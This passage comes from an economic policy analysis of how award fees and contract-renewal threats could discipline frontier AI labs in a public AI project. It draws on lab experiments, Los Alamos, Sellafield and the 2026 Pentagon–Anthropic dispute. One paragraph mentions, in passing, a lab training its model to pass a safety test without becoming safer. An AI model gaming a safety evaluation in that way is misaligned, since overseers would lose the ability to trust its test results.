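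The bonus worked much like an award fee. The buyer promised an amount, saw the quality of the work and then decided how much to pay, with no obligation to keep the promise. In the versions without the threat of being dropped, a buyer that hired the same seller twice in a row had to keep making that seller offers, at no less than the previous price, until the seller left or the game ended.

In lasting relationships, average quality was:

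- 8.4 when buyers could drop sellers but not pay bonuses;
- 5.5 when they could do neither;
- 8.2 when they could pay bonuses but not drop sellers.

So a discretionary bonus and the threat of losing future business worked about equally well. The table shows how the whole market, including one-off dealings, did when buyers could use both. It gives buyers' and sellers' total gains as a share of the maximum possible.

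| | Buyer can drop the seller | Buyer cannot drop a rehired seller |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price only | 64% | about 52% |
| Fixed price plus discretionary bonus | 69% | about 63% |

Either incentive alone raised the total by 11 or 12 percentage points, and adding the second raised it by only another five or six. This supports combining them, but it also suggests that their effects overlap substantially. The threat of dropping a seller did save buyers money, because without it they had to pay larger bonuses to get the same quality.

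Bonuses also changed how buyers behaved. Relationships lasted an average of 2.2 rounds when buyers could use both bonuses and the threat, compared with 5.9 when they had only the threat. A project that introduced generous fees might likewise become less interested in keeping the same lab for long, which would make its promises of future work less valuable.

When buyers could not drop a seller after hiring them a second time, sellers worked unusually hard in the first round to get rehired. Once they had this security, 54% of them lowered their quality, compared with 23% of sellers that buyers could still drop. An award-term clause that gives a contractor several secure years at once could also lead to lower quality. Brookhaven's clause partly avoids this, because the contractor always has another year to earn and can lose earned years after a grave failure.

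The experiment probably makes both incentives look more effective than they would be in government contracting. The student buyers were spending their own money and paid clearly larger bonuses for better work, whereas NASA officials tended to pay award fees almost in full. The students also almost always stopped buying from a seller that delivered very low quality. They could easily find another seller, but a government may find it much harder to dismiss a major contractor. The result shows that the two incentives can be about equally strong when buyers use both properly, but it doesn't show which one officials would misuse more.

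The stakes were also small. The students earned about €25 each for under two hours and knew exactly when the market would end. Managers may respond differently to a contract that their company depends on, especially if they expect to change jobs before it comes up for renewal.

### Award terms and fees in real contracts

London's bus contracts resemble award terms more closely than any of these examples do. The city's transport authority hires private companies to run its routes. It has offered them contract extensions for running a route reliably, and has also paid them cash bonuses for doing so. If buses become more punctual under such a contract, the improvement could come from the extension, the cash or closer monitoring.

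A researcher could separate the first two, because they reward different improvements. In an invented example, an operator's reliability is scored from 0 to 10. Each point earns the operator £20,000 a year in cash, and a score of 6 or more also earns it an extension with a rent of £150,000.

| Operator's current score | Gain from one more point |
|---|---|
| 2 | £20,000, and the extension is still far off |
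| 5 | £170,000 |
| 8 | £20,000, and the extension is already safe |

If operators care about the extension, those just below the threshold should improve more than the rest. If they care only about the cash, operators scoring 5 and 8 should try about equally hard, provided another point is about as difficult for each to gain.

Another test is whether punctuality drops straight after the authority decides on the extension. Cash payments still depend on reliability after that decision, but the extension doesn't, so a drop would suggest that the prospect of an extension had helped keep punctuality up. Figures for the whole network before and after the contracts came in can't separate the effect of the extension from that of the cash, however large the improvement.

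Even a clear result for buses would be weak evidence about quality that can't be verified. An authority can time buses and write the times into a payment formula, so cash incentives should work well there.

None of these field studies compares an award term with a fee in otherwise similar contracts, though a thorough search of agencies' own evaluations might find such a comparison. Without one, the Federal Acquisition Institute's suggestion in favour of award terms remains untested, and the best direct comparison is the experiment with students in Bonn.

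A fair field test would put the same amount at stake in both kinds of contract. If an agency offered Northgate a two-year extension with a rent of $800,000, the comparison contract should put about $800,000 of fee at risk, or somewhat less to allow for the delay before the extension begins. The agency would also need many similar contracts and would have to assign the two incentives at random. Otherwise, officials might give award terms to the contractors they already trusted, which would make award terms look more effective than they were.

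A public AI project would have too few labs to run such a trial itself. Governments could run one on ordinary research or maintenance contracts before the project had to choose.

### Failures that are rare and severe

Road builders, bus operators and software firms often make small mistakes, so a buyer can learn within a year or two which ones are careless. But even a careless AI lab might not have a dangerous failure during its contract.

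Suppose a careful lab has a 0.5% chance of a disaster each year and a careless one has a 2% chance. About 90% of careless labs would get through five years without a disaster, compared with 98% of careful ones. A project that renewed the contract of every lab that had avoided a disaster would keep most of the careless labs.

The incentive to be careful would be weak too. In the earlier example, a lab's place in the project was worth $234 million. If the lab would lose its place only after a disaster, carelessness would raise its chance of losing it by 1.5 percentage points a year, an expected loss of about $3.5 million a year. A lab that could save $10 million a year by cutting back on precautions would do so. The $50 million fee would be an even weaker deterrent, with an expected loss of $750,000.

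Acea judged contractors on their precautions instead of their accidents, and this part of the evidence carries over best to AI labs. A project could inspect a lab at random times and check whether it had restricted access to its models, completed the agreed tests and reported the problems it found. The Italian results suggest that contractors respond quickly when such checks affect their chances of future work.

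These results don't establish that better compliance prevents disasters. Andreyanov and colleagues value the safety improvement at €3.5 million to €5.3 million a year, but they never observed a fall in deaths. They used an old rule of thumb from industrial safety, which assumes one fatal accident for every 200,000 to 300,000 small departures from safe behaviour. On this assumption, the reform prevented 0.5 to 0.8 fatal accidents a year. They then counted four deaths per accident, because a typical site had four workers.

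That would mean two or three lives saved a year. But a search of local newspapers found only four deaths in 15 years on jobs that Acea had commissioned, so the estimate is almost certainly too high, although the reform may still have prevented some deaths. The blackout figures are much better evidence because blackouts are common enough to count.

For AI, we don't even have a rule of thumb connecting small lapses with disasters. A lab could pass every check on a project's list and still build a dangerous system, because nobody knew which checks to include. In electrical work, by contrast, people have long known which precautions matter.

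The largest difference between Acea's contractors and AI labs may be how hard it is to comply. Some of Acea's items, such as helmets and warning signs, could be put right in less than a month without extraordinary expense, and contractors tended to fix these first. An AI lab might have to delay a valuable model for months to investigate a worrying test result. It would gain far more from cheating, so it would need to have far more to lose for the same kind of incentive to work.

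None of this evidence covers a contractor whose worst work looks fine to the buyer for years, which is the case that matters most for AI safety. A lab might satisfy a safety test by training its model to pass without making it safer, whereas inspectors can see whether a worker is wearing a helmet. The field studies either deal with things that inspectors can check or don't measure quality at all. The Bonn and Zurich experiments deal with quality that no court enforces, but at the end of each round the buyer learned exactly how good the work was.

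## Will the buyer carry out the threat to end the contract?

The prospect of future business gives a contractor a reason to do good work only if the contractor believes it could lose the contract for bad work. A government that wants to replace the operator of a nuclear weapons laboratory has to find another organisation able to run it, and has to keep the work going in the meantime. A public AI project would have the same problem if it wanted to replace a frontier lab.

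Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico is probably the best test on record. Its operator could earn extra years through award terms in its contract but repeatedly failed to, and the government eventually let the contract run out. Before that, officials granted the operator one extra year, took it away and then gave it back. The operator's ratings were too low to earn that year both when officials first granted it and when they restored it.

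### The Los Alamos contract

The University of California ran Los Alamos alone from the Second World War until 2006. It did so as a nonprofit for around $8 million a year, according to *More WIPP Fallout* (2014), a press release from Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a group that monitors the laboratory. After a series of security problems, the government invited bids and chose Los Alamos National Security, a company the university had formed with the engineering firm Bechtel and two other contractors. The company worked for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons.

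The contract had seven base years, and the company could earn up to thirteen more, one at a time, which would extend it to September 2026. Each year the company also received a fixed fee and could earn a larger at-risk fee.

In each fiscal year from 2008 to 2011, the company earned an extension and between 81% and 84% of its fee at risk, according to figures in NNSA's *Amendment of Solicitation/Modification of Contract* (2013). By 2012 it needed at least 80% to qualify for an extension. If the same threshold applied earlier, the company cleared it by only 1 to 4 percentage points each year. It may have done just enough to qualify, or officials may have been reluctant to give a score that would deny it another year.

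### The 2012 waivers

For fiscal 2012, local officials recommended paying the company 74% of the fee at risk, after a project to upgrade the fences, cameras and sensors around its plutonium facility had gone badly over budget. NNSA's *FY 2012 Performance Evaluation Report* (2018) calls the award term a "higher-order incentive" and records that the company hadn't earned one. A senior official restored the award term, according to a note in the report.

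The official was Neile Miller, then NNSA's second in command. *Lab received NNSA waiver* (Severance, 2013) describes the paperwork, on which someone had scratched out "no" and written "yes". Miller wanted to recognise that the company had accepted full responsibility for the security project and was moving aggressively to fix it. The department's head of procurement granted a one-time waiver of the 80% rule, and the company agreed to pay $10 million towards the project. In the same decision, Miller cut the company's fee by a further $2.6 million, which left it with 68%.

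So she penalized the company through its fee but let it keep the year. There is a reasonable case for this, because a buyer that wants contractors to admit mistakes has to treat them better when they do, and a public AI project would also want its contractors to admit mistakes. But the contract tied the extension to a score, and the company now knew that officials might grant the extension despite a low score.

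Miller did something similar at Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory in California that Bechtel and the University of California also helped run. Its operator had earned 78% of its at-risk fee. Miller added $541,527, which raised the share to 80% and gave the operator another year on a contract that had just paid $44.5 million in fees. NNSA published no reason, according to Exchange Monitor's *LIVERMORE EARNED AWARD TERM AFTER NNSA HQ INTERVENTION* (2014).

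In its defence, NNSA said that a rating must reflect all of a contractor's work and not just one project, according to Government Executive's *NNSA Defends Contract Extensions but Congressional Scrutiny Expected* (2013). In the same article, Allison Bawden of the Government Accountability Office wondered whether future bidders would take such contract terms as seriously. Congress then told NNSA to report any further waivers to the congressional armed services and appropriations committees, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Nuclear Contractor’s Award Fee Slashed by 90 Percent*.

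### The burst drum

For fiscal 2013, NNSA tightened the rules so that strong results in most areas could no longer make up for a weak one. For the first time, neither laboratory earned an extension. Los Alamos received 82% of its at-risk fee overall but only 49% for operations, according to *NNSA RELEASES DETAILED FY 2013 FEE INFO FOR WEAPONS COMPLEX SITES* (Schneider and Jacobson, 2014).

In February 2014 a drum of plutonium waste packed by Los Alamos burst in the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository. The accident exposed 21 workers to low doses of radiation and shut the repository for about three years. The Los Angeles Times article *Los Alamos lab contractor loses $57 million over nuclear waste accident* (2015) put the eventual cost at close to $1 billion.

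In December 2014 NNSA gave the company zero for operations and paid it $6.25 million out of a possible $63.4 million in fees. *PERs Highlight Very Different Years for Los Alamos, Livermore in FY 2014* (Jacobson, 2015) shows that NNSA also took away the $18.2 million the company had earned for its other work and the $17.1 million fixed fee it was due, leaving only the fee for work it had done for other agencies. NNSA also refused an extension and revoked one it had granted earlier, which brought the end of the contract forward to September 2017.

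The company had reported the waste violations itself. NNSA's *Los Alamos National Security, LLC Fiscal Year 2014 Performance Evaluation Report (PER)* (2014) acknowledges this but still rates operations "Unsatisfactory". Two years earlier, the company had earned an extra year on its contract by accepting responsibility for a cost overrun. A contractor comparing the two decisions could reasonably conclude that candour does little good after a disaster.

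In fiscal 2015 the company needed at least 51% in every category. Snodgrass (2016), in *LANL Narrowly Missed Contract Extension Goal*, gives the scores:

- nuclear weapons, 88%;
- reducing nuclear threats, 87%;
- work for the department and other partners, 96%;
- science and engineering, 92%;
- leadership, 60%;
- operations and infrastructure, 49%.

The score for operations was far better than the previous year's zero. But in May 2015 an electrical explosion burned a worker over 30% of his body, and NNSA's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Fiscal Year 2015 Performance Evaluation Report (PER)* (2015) describes the accident as the culmination of a worsening run of incidents. Operations accounted for 30% of the $39 million fee at risk, so the missing two percentage points were worth about $234,000. Because of those two points, the company also lost its last chance of an extension.

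The weakness of a threshold is that a small difference in score can have a large effect. The company lost the chance to stay for years because officials scored it at 49% for operations, and it would have kept that chance at 51%. Officials who know this will be tempted to adjust the score to get the outcome they want, as Miller had openly done at Livermore.

### The year that NNSA gave back

The laboratory's director told staff in a memo on 17 December 2015 that the company had not earned another year on its contract, but that the government had offered it an extension anyway. *LANL Contract Goes Out For Bid After 2017* (Clark, 2015) reprints the memo.

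The following May, NNSA granted a "final Award Term" that ran to September 2018. According to *Los Alamos National Laboratory M&O Contract Extended 1 Year* (Schneidmiller, 2016), NNSA said it needed time to reorganise the clean-up of old waste at the site and to run a competition. According to *Los Alamos contract extended for another year* (Kramer, 2016), it was also about to choose a new operator for a third weapons laboratory, Sandia, and would have struggled to run both competitions at once. NNSA had announced in 2011 that it would open the Sandia contract to bids, and had then extended it several times.

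The year that NNSA gave back was the same one that Miller had granted by waiver in 2012 and NNSA had revoked in 2014.

| Fiscal year judged | Fee withheld | Did the ratings earn an extension? | NNSA's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $14.9 million | No | Granted October 2017 to September 2018 |
| 2013 | $7.6 million | No | Granted nothing |
| 2014 | $57.2 million | No | Granted nothing and revoked the year from October 2017 |
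| 2015 | $10.0 million | No | Granted nothing, then restored the year from October 2017 |

NNSA reduced the fee every time the company fell short. It withheld the extension in two years out of four, and in a third year it refused the extension and then relented. The last extension was less of a reward than the first, because NNSA announced at the same time that there would be no more. NNSA still gave the company an extra year of fees, because it wasn't ready to replace the company.

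### How much the company lost

Tabirian (2016), in *Los Alamos Lab Tripped Up by Another Hazardous Year*, estimated that the lost years were worth $17 billion to $19 billion, roughly the laboratory's budget of $2.2 billion a year over the eight or nine years to 2026. As with Northgate, nearly all of that revenue would have gone on costs.

The company's fees for fiscal 2015 were $51.7 million. Eight more years at that rate would have brought in about $414 million, a little over 2% of the reported figure. That estimate is too high, because by 2015 the company could no longer stay until 2026. It had already missed two extensions and forfeited a third, so the latest possible end date was September 2023. After NNSA restored the year ending in September 2018, the company still stood to lose five years, with fees of about $259 million. At a discount factor of 0.9, those fees were worth about $139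 million in late 2015, since the first of them would have arrived four years later.

By comparison, NNSA withheld about $90 million in fees over the four years in the table. Losing the contract was therefore a penalty about one and a half times as large, whereas the headline figure would make it about 200 times as large.

The same numbers show roughly how credible the threat had to be. In fiscal 2015 the company had $39 million of fee at risk and $139 million of later fees to lose. The contract was the stronger incentive if the company saw more than a 28% chance that failing would lose it the later fees. If only half of those fees were rent, because the partners could have earned the rest elsewhere, the chance had to be above 56%. A chance that high would have been hard to believe after the waivers of 2012, though more plausible after the revocation of 2014. Both percentages assume that the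 company expected to lose its whole fee at risk. If it expected to lose only the $10 million that NNSA actually withheld, the thresholds fall to about 7% and 14%.

Neither incentive prevented the accident. Livermore's record is slightly more encouraging. Its operator missed an extension for fiscal 2013, replaced its director, and earned both an extension and 87% of its at-risk fee the next year. But the lost extension may have contributed little to the improvement, because the director had announced his resignation in October 2013, before NNSA published the ratings, and the company had also just lost 60% of its fee for leadership.

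### Old partners in new teams

Four teams bid for the contract to run Los Alamos. Triad National Security, a partnership of the research organisation Battelle, Texas A&M University and the University of California, won it in June 2018. The University of California, which had run the laboratory since the 1940s, therefore stayed on even though it had been a leading partner in the company that lost the contract.

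Three of the four bidding teams included a member of the outgoing company, so the competition drew fewer new contractors than the number of bids suggests. According to Exchange Monitor, Bechtel bid with Purdue University, and BWX Technologies, another of the old partners, bid with the engineering firm Jacobs. Bidding was also expensive. The University of Texas system set aside about $4.5 million for its bid. NNSA first proposed a maximum fee of $30 million a year, then raised it to $50 million after potential bidders objected.

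The old partners didn't do badly elsewhere either. Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts*, a list dated 7 July 2026, shows that:

- the University of California, Bechtel and Babcock & Wilcox are still partners at Livermore;
- BWX Technologies is part of the team cleaning up old waste at Los Alamos, under a contract from December 2017;
- Bechtel has run the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, the repository that the drum shut down, under a contract from November 2022.

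These firms may have deserved the work, since a consortium can fail without every member being at fault, and few firms can run a nuclear site. But a contractor deciding how careful to be would notice that losing Los Alamos didn't shut any of these partners out of the business. An AI project that hired a consortium of labs would be sensible to record which partner was responsible for what, so that each partner's past-performance rating could later reflect its own work.

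The company's last years also show that a contractor can work well with no extension left to earn. NNSA rated it "very good" for fiscal 2016 and paid it nearly $60 million (Associated Press 2017). The fee could explain the good work, but so could the partners' hope of winning the next contract.

### Whether safety improved

Replacing an operator is a poor sanction if the new one is no safer. Defense Daily's *GAO Finds That Los Alamos Safety Culture ‘Needs Improvement,’ According To NNSA* reports that Triad, the new operator, had made the laboratory a little safer, but that NNSA thought Triad had more to do.

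Triad's ratings are much better than its predecessor's. In *Fiscal Year (FY) 2024 Award Fee Determination*, Robbins (2024) rated it "Excellent", at 91%. Its rating fell one grade to "Very Good" for fiscal 2025, according to Exchange Monitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025*.

The safety incidents look more familiar:

- Department of Energy's *Preliminary Notice of Violation, Triad National Security, LLC* (2023) concerns a series of nuclear safety events at the plutonium facility between February and July 2021.
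- In May 2024 workers discovered that plutonium-238 had escaped from a sealed source and contaminated people. An enforcement letter from the Department of Energy (2026) told Triad that the incident raised concerns its managers needed to address.
- In February 2026 an electrical arc flash injured someone at one of the laboratory's wells. The Department of Energy (2026) is investigating this accident, which was of the same type as the one that helped to end the previous contract.

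Triad earned its "Excellent" rating for the year in which the May 2024 contamination happened. One incident can occur in a good year, so the rating isn't necessarily wrong, but the contamination is a reason not to treat ratings as a measure of safety.

A list of incidents can't show whether the laboratory has become more or less dangerous, and the work has also changed. Triad was never responsible for the old waste, and it is preparing for more plutonium work while "routine breakdowns persist", according to Exchange Monitor's *Los Alamos gets plutonium safety basis approved by NNSA, DNFSB says* (2026). The safest conclusion is that replacing the operator brought at most a modest improvement.

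This is less surprising given how little changed at the lab. About 12,000 people worked at Los Alamos in 2018, most of them for the operator, and the great majority kept working in the same buildings under a new employer. The new partners brought in senior managers and their own ways of running things. If an accident is caused by old equipment or by habits that thousands of people share, replacing the contractor won't remove those causes quickly.

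### Five options at once

Triad's contract had a five-year base period followed by five one-year options, instead of award terms. NNSA could still have used the options as an annual test. But in December 2022, eleven months before the base period ended, it exercised all five at once, extending the contract to the end of October 2028. It had already done the same that year at Sandia and at its site in Nevada.

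*LANL prime is latest to have entire option package picked up* (Leone, 2022) explains why NNSA exercised all the options in the contract. The agency was in the middle of large construction projects and several weapons programmes, and its head, Jill Hruby, said that one-year extensions had been "incredibly destabilizing". Managers who may be gone in two years find it hard to recruit people or plan a ten-year project.

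NNSA was therefore willing to give up some of its hold over contractors in return for stability. In Falk and colleagues' experiment, more than half of the sellers lowered their quality once buyers could no longer drop them. Triad's ratings show no such collapse after 2022, perhaps because NNSA still judged its work and set its fee every year. In practice, the fee has become NNSA's main way to discipline Triad from year to year, while the prospect of future business influences Triad only over a much longer period.

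NNSA also intends to space out its competitions, holding about one every two years. Six of its eight contracts were due to expire in 2026 and 2027, and NNSA's *System of Management and Operating Contracts* argues that running so many competitions together would overload the agency's staff and leave bidders without enough good managers to propose. The newest contract, for the Pantex weapons plant in Texas, has a five-year base period and three five-year options, so it could last until 2044.

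The table combines the current end dates with NNSA's provisional schedule.

| Site | Current end date | Fiscal year of next planned competition |
|---|---|---|
| Savannah River | September 2027 | 2026 |
| Y-12 | September 2027 | 2027 |
| Nevada | November 2027 | 2029 |
| Kansas City | September 2030 | 2030 |
| Livermore | September 2031 | 2032 |
| Sandia | April 2027 | 2036 |
| Los Alamos | October 2028 | 2038 |

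Official sources disagree about when the Livermore contract ends. The department's July 2026 list gives September 2026, while NNSA's paper gives September 2031, with a possible further year. The later date is very probably right, because NNSA's paper states that the agency has formally extended the contract. For Savannah River, the July list is out of date. *NNSA Extends Savannah River Site Contract with SRNS Through 2027* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NNSA used its last option to extend that contract in August, because it was behind schedule in choosing a new operator. The incumbent got another year, worth up to $2.3 billion in revenue.

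If NNSA keeps to its plan, Triad will have run Los Alamos for about twenty years before it has to compete again, the same length of time its predecessor could have stayed by earning every extension. The plan isn't binding. An extension beyond 2028 needs a performance review and the Secretary of Energy's approval, and NNSA may change the schedule if a contractor does badly. But when the published schedule puts the next competition a decade away, a contractor has less reason to fear that poor work this year will bring it forward.

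NNSA has also had difficulty replacing contractors at two other sites, Pantex and the Y-12 plant in Tennessee. Consolidated Nuclear Security won the contract for both in 2012 but could not start until 2014, because one of the firms it was replacing protested. It earned only 57% of its award fee in its first fifteen months, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA Releases Site Performance Evaluation Reports* (2016). NNSA later tried to replace the company, but cancelled the competition and extended its contract, Exchange Monitor reported. The company has since lost Pantex but still runs Y-12.

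### Sellafield, Fermilab and Intelsat

Britain had a similar experience at Sellafield, its largest nuclear site, which the public Nuclear Decommissioning Authority owns. In 2008 the authority hired a consortium, Nuclear Management Partners, under a contract that could last 17 years. In 2013 it extended the contract by five years, although Parliament's Public Accounts Committee had criticised delays and rising costs. In January 2015 the government announced that it would end the contract early.

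Ministers' official reason for ending the contract was that this type of contract did not suit a site with so much technical uncertainty, though performance was part of the background. In 2016 the authority took direct ownership of Sellafield Ltd, the company that employed the workforce, rather than hiring a rival. The consortium had held the company's shares only while it had the contract, so the authority could remove the owners without moving the staff. A buyer that can take over the work itself can make a believable threat to end the contract even without a rival bidder.

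The University of Chicago and an association of universities had together run Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, since 2007. The Department of Energy invited bids for the contract and in September 2024 chose Fermi Forward Discovery Group, whose partners are the same university and the same association. The new contract lasts until the end of 2029 and could run to the end of 2044. Performance probably played a part in the decision to hold a competition, since the department had given the old operator poor marks for managing projects. But as at Los Alamos, an organisation that lost the contract still helped run the laboratory afterwards.

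As Forethought describes, COMSAT lost its role as manager of the satellite network Intelsat because the founding agreements of 1964 had required the members to renegotiate, and everyone expected the new terms to favour the United States less. COMSAT's performance had no obvious bearing on its removal. Under its management, the network reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. An AI project could likewise set a date at the start for reconsidering its central contractor, but a date alone gives the contractor no reason to work harder.

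| Case | Was performance the reason? | Who took over? |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 2018 | Yes | A new team that included one of the old partners |
| Sellafield, 2016 | Partly, though not officially | The public owner |
| Fermilab, 2024 | Probably in part | A new company with the same main partners |
| COMSAT, 1973 to 1979 | No | Intelsat itself |

The four cases suggest that a buyer can end even a very important contract, usually after several years, and that the old contractor often keeps some of the work. But four cases are too few to show how often buyers carry out threats to end a contract, especially since dismissals attract more attention than renewals.

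### What made replacement possible

Los Alamos had several advantages that a public AI project might lack. The government owned the site, buildings and equipment, so the outgoing company could not withhold anything essential. The staff could change employer without moving. Other organisations were ready to take over. Battelle, for example, is a partner in six other laboratories on the department's list. NNSA expected the handover itself to take only about four months.

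In MacAskill's sketch of an AI project, the project would own the models. This is a good start, but a model is of limited use without the software that trains and runs it, the data, the computers and the people who understand how they fit together. If the project dismissed a lab that owned the data centres and employed the researchers, it could be left with a model that it could run but not improve. Researchers might also refuse to leave the lab, particularly if they held shares in it.

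A project could plan for this before it signed the first contract. It could own or lease the computers itself. It could place the staff in a separate company whose shares would pass to the next operator, as at Sellafield. And it could give a second lab enough real work that the lab could take over the rest. The second lab could also check the first lab's results.

These measures would have drawbacks. Giving a second lab access to the models would create another place from which someone could steal them, and researchers in a separate company might learn less from their colleagues on the commercial side. The benefit could still be large, because a project that dropped a lab one time in two instead of one time in ten would make its threat five times as strong.

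The project would also need enough officials to run a competition at short notice. NNSA had several willing bidders for Los Alamos, but it took almost three years to replace the operator after announcing that the operator had failed, partly because NNSA's staff were busy with Sandia. If an AI project took that long to act on a serious breach, the lab would have a very different generation of models by then.

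Making a contractor easy to replace can also limit what replacing it achieves. Los Alamos could change operators smoothly because nearly all of the people stayed, which is probably also why its safety record changed so little. An AI project that kept the same researchers, models and software under a new operator might also keep the problem that prompted the switch. To change how people worked, it would have to replace more than the firm at the top, and each additional change would make the switch slower and riskier.

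A project can take part of the work away from a lab and let it keep the rest. After the drum burst, the Department of Energy took the clean-up of old waste out of the main Los Alamos contract and gave it to another team, which started work in April 2018, while the rest of the laboratory carried on. Even this took four years, and in the meantime the company that had packed the drum received an interim contract, worth up to $309.8 million, to continue the clean-up. But a buyer can more easily carry out a threat to remove one part of the work than a threat to end the whole contract. An AI project could transfer a lab's security testing or its most sensitive training runs to another lab, if it had written the contract so that those parts could be separated.

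## How much would a frontier lab lose by being dropped?

In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, a two-year agreement to build prototypes for national security. Anthropic announced a ceiling of $200 million, or about $100 million a year if the department spent all of it. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing it made that November. At that rate, the agreement would supply about 0.15% of its annual revenue.

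The rent would be even smaller, because the lab could use the engineers and computers that served the department to serve someone else. For a lab short of computing capacity, the rent might be close to zero.

But the agreement was also a way into a larger market. In March 2026, Anthropic's executives said in court filings that they expected more than $500 million a year from the public sector in 2026 and billions within five years, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. The table compares such sums with Anthropic's annual revenue at two points in 2026. The earlier rate comes from Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which gives reported revenue of $4.8 billion for the first quarter.

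| | Amount per year | Share of revenue, first-quarter rate | Share of revenue, third-quarter rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2025 agreement, at its ceiling | $100 million | 0.5% | 0.15% |
| Defense Department revenue that Anthropic expected to lose at once | $150 million | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| All expected public-sector revenue | $500 million | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| A loss of $2 billion across the whole business | $2 billion | 10% | 3% |

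Anthropic's revenue grew about three and a half times in six months, so a threat to withdraw a given contract lost most of its force. If a public AI project signed a five-year contract with a lab growing this fast, the lab might no longer need the money by the second year.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

In early 2026 the Defense Department (the Pentagon) threatened to drop Anthropic and then did, though the quality of the company's work was not the problem. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), government customers had given Anthropic only positive feedback on Claude's performance, and the Pentagon had granted the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

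The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about Anthropic's terms of use, which ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic removed most restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

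On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that their concerns were understandable, but that he had many other suppliers and none of them would have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave them three days to agree. If they refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets the government exclude companies that might expose it to spying or sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

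Two days later, Anthropic's chief executive gave his reasons for refusing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that the law has not caught up with AI surveillance. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also thought current models were too unreliable for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

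The Pentagon held that the government, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. It had no intention of using Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on practical grounds, arguing that if a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential system, commanders can't be sure what the system will do. That is a serious concern for anyone planning an operation around the system.

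On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) describes how OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" and set limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons by referring to existing laws and Pentagon policies. After a public backlash, it added a sentence ruling out intentional domestic surveillance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted the company had rushed the deal. He also told staff that at least one competitor, presumably xAI, would offer to do whatever the government wanted.

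Such competitors made the Pentagon's threat believable. The Pentagon said that by mid-June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*). That took under four months, compared with almost three years to replace the operator of Los Alamos. However, the Pentagon was replacing a product that several companies sold, and a count of workflows doesn't show how important the remaining ones were.

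The threat was believable, but it didn't work. In the self-enforcement condition, *p* and *q* were both close to 1, because the Pentagon was certain to notice an open refusal and very likely to act on it. The rent from the contract was too small. Anthropic also held out against the much larger threat of the designation, which suggests that it cared about more than money. Amodei said in his statement that Anthropic had earlier chosen to give up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Other labs may be easier to influence. OpenAI faced the same buyer and reached an agreement within days.

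### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the company challenged them in two courts.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the designation, with an official writing that the two sides were "very close". She also found that Anthropic had no way to access Claude once the Pentagon had installed it on a national security system, so there was less reason to fear sabotage. Lin blocked the government-wide ban and the order to military contractors, but stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier.

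On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority thought the designation was reasonable after Anthropic's refusal and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail.

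On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government.

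For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its own supply chain but can't stop contractors from using Claude in unrelated work. A public AI project would probably face a similar limit. It could decline to renew a lab's contract fairly freely, but a court might examine its motives and procedures if it also tried to damage the lab's other business.

### What the designation cost

Most of the harm Anthropic described came from losing other business. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the court in March that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". By September the company estimated that it had already lost billions of dollars of business. Even $2 billion would be twenty times the yearly ceiling of the 2025 agreement.

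The March filings gave some examples:

- one partner switched a project for the Food and Drug Administration to a rival model, ending expected sales of more than $100 million;
- talks with financial institutions over contracts worth about $180 million ran into trouble;
- a financial technology company halved a $10 million contract;
- more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it.

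These figures need some caution, since Anthropic was asking the courts for urgent help and had a reason to emphasise its losses. Four days before the company sued, Amodei (2026) assured customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation did not affect the vast majority of them. The figures and this assurance could both be accurate, because a bank may avoid a company that is fighting the government even when no law requires it to. Rao's estimate also allowed for customers who read the ban more broadly than they needed to.

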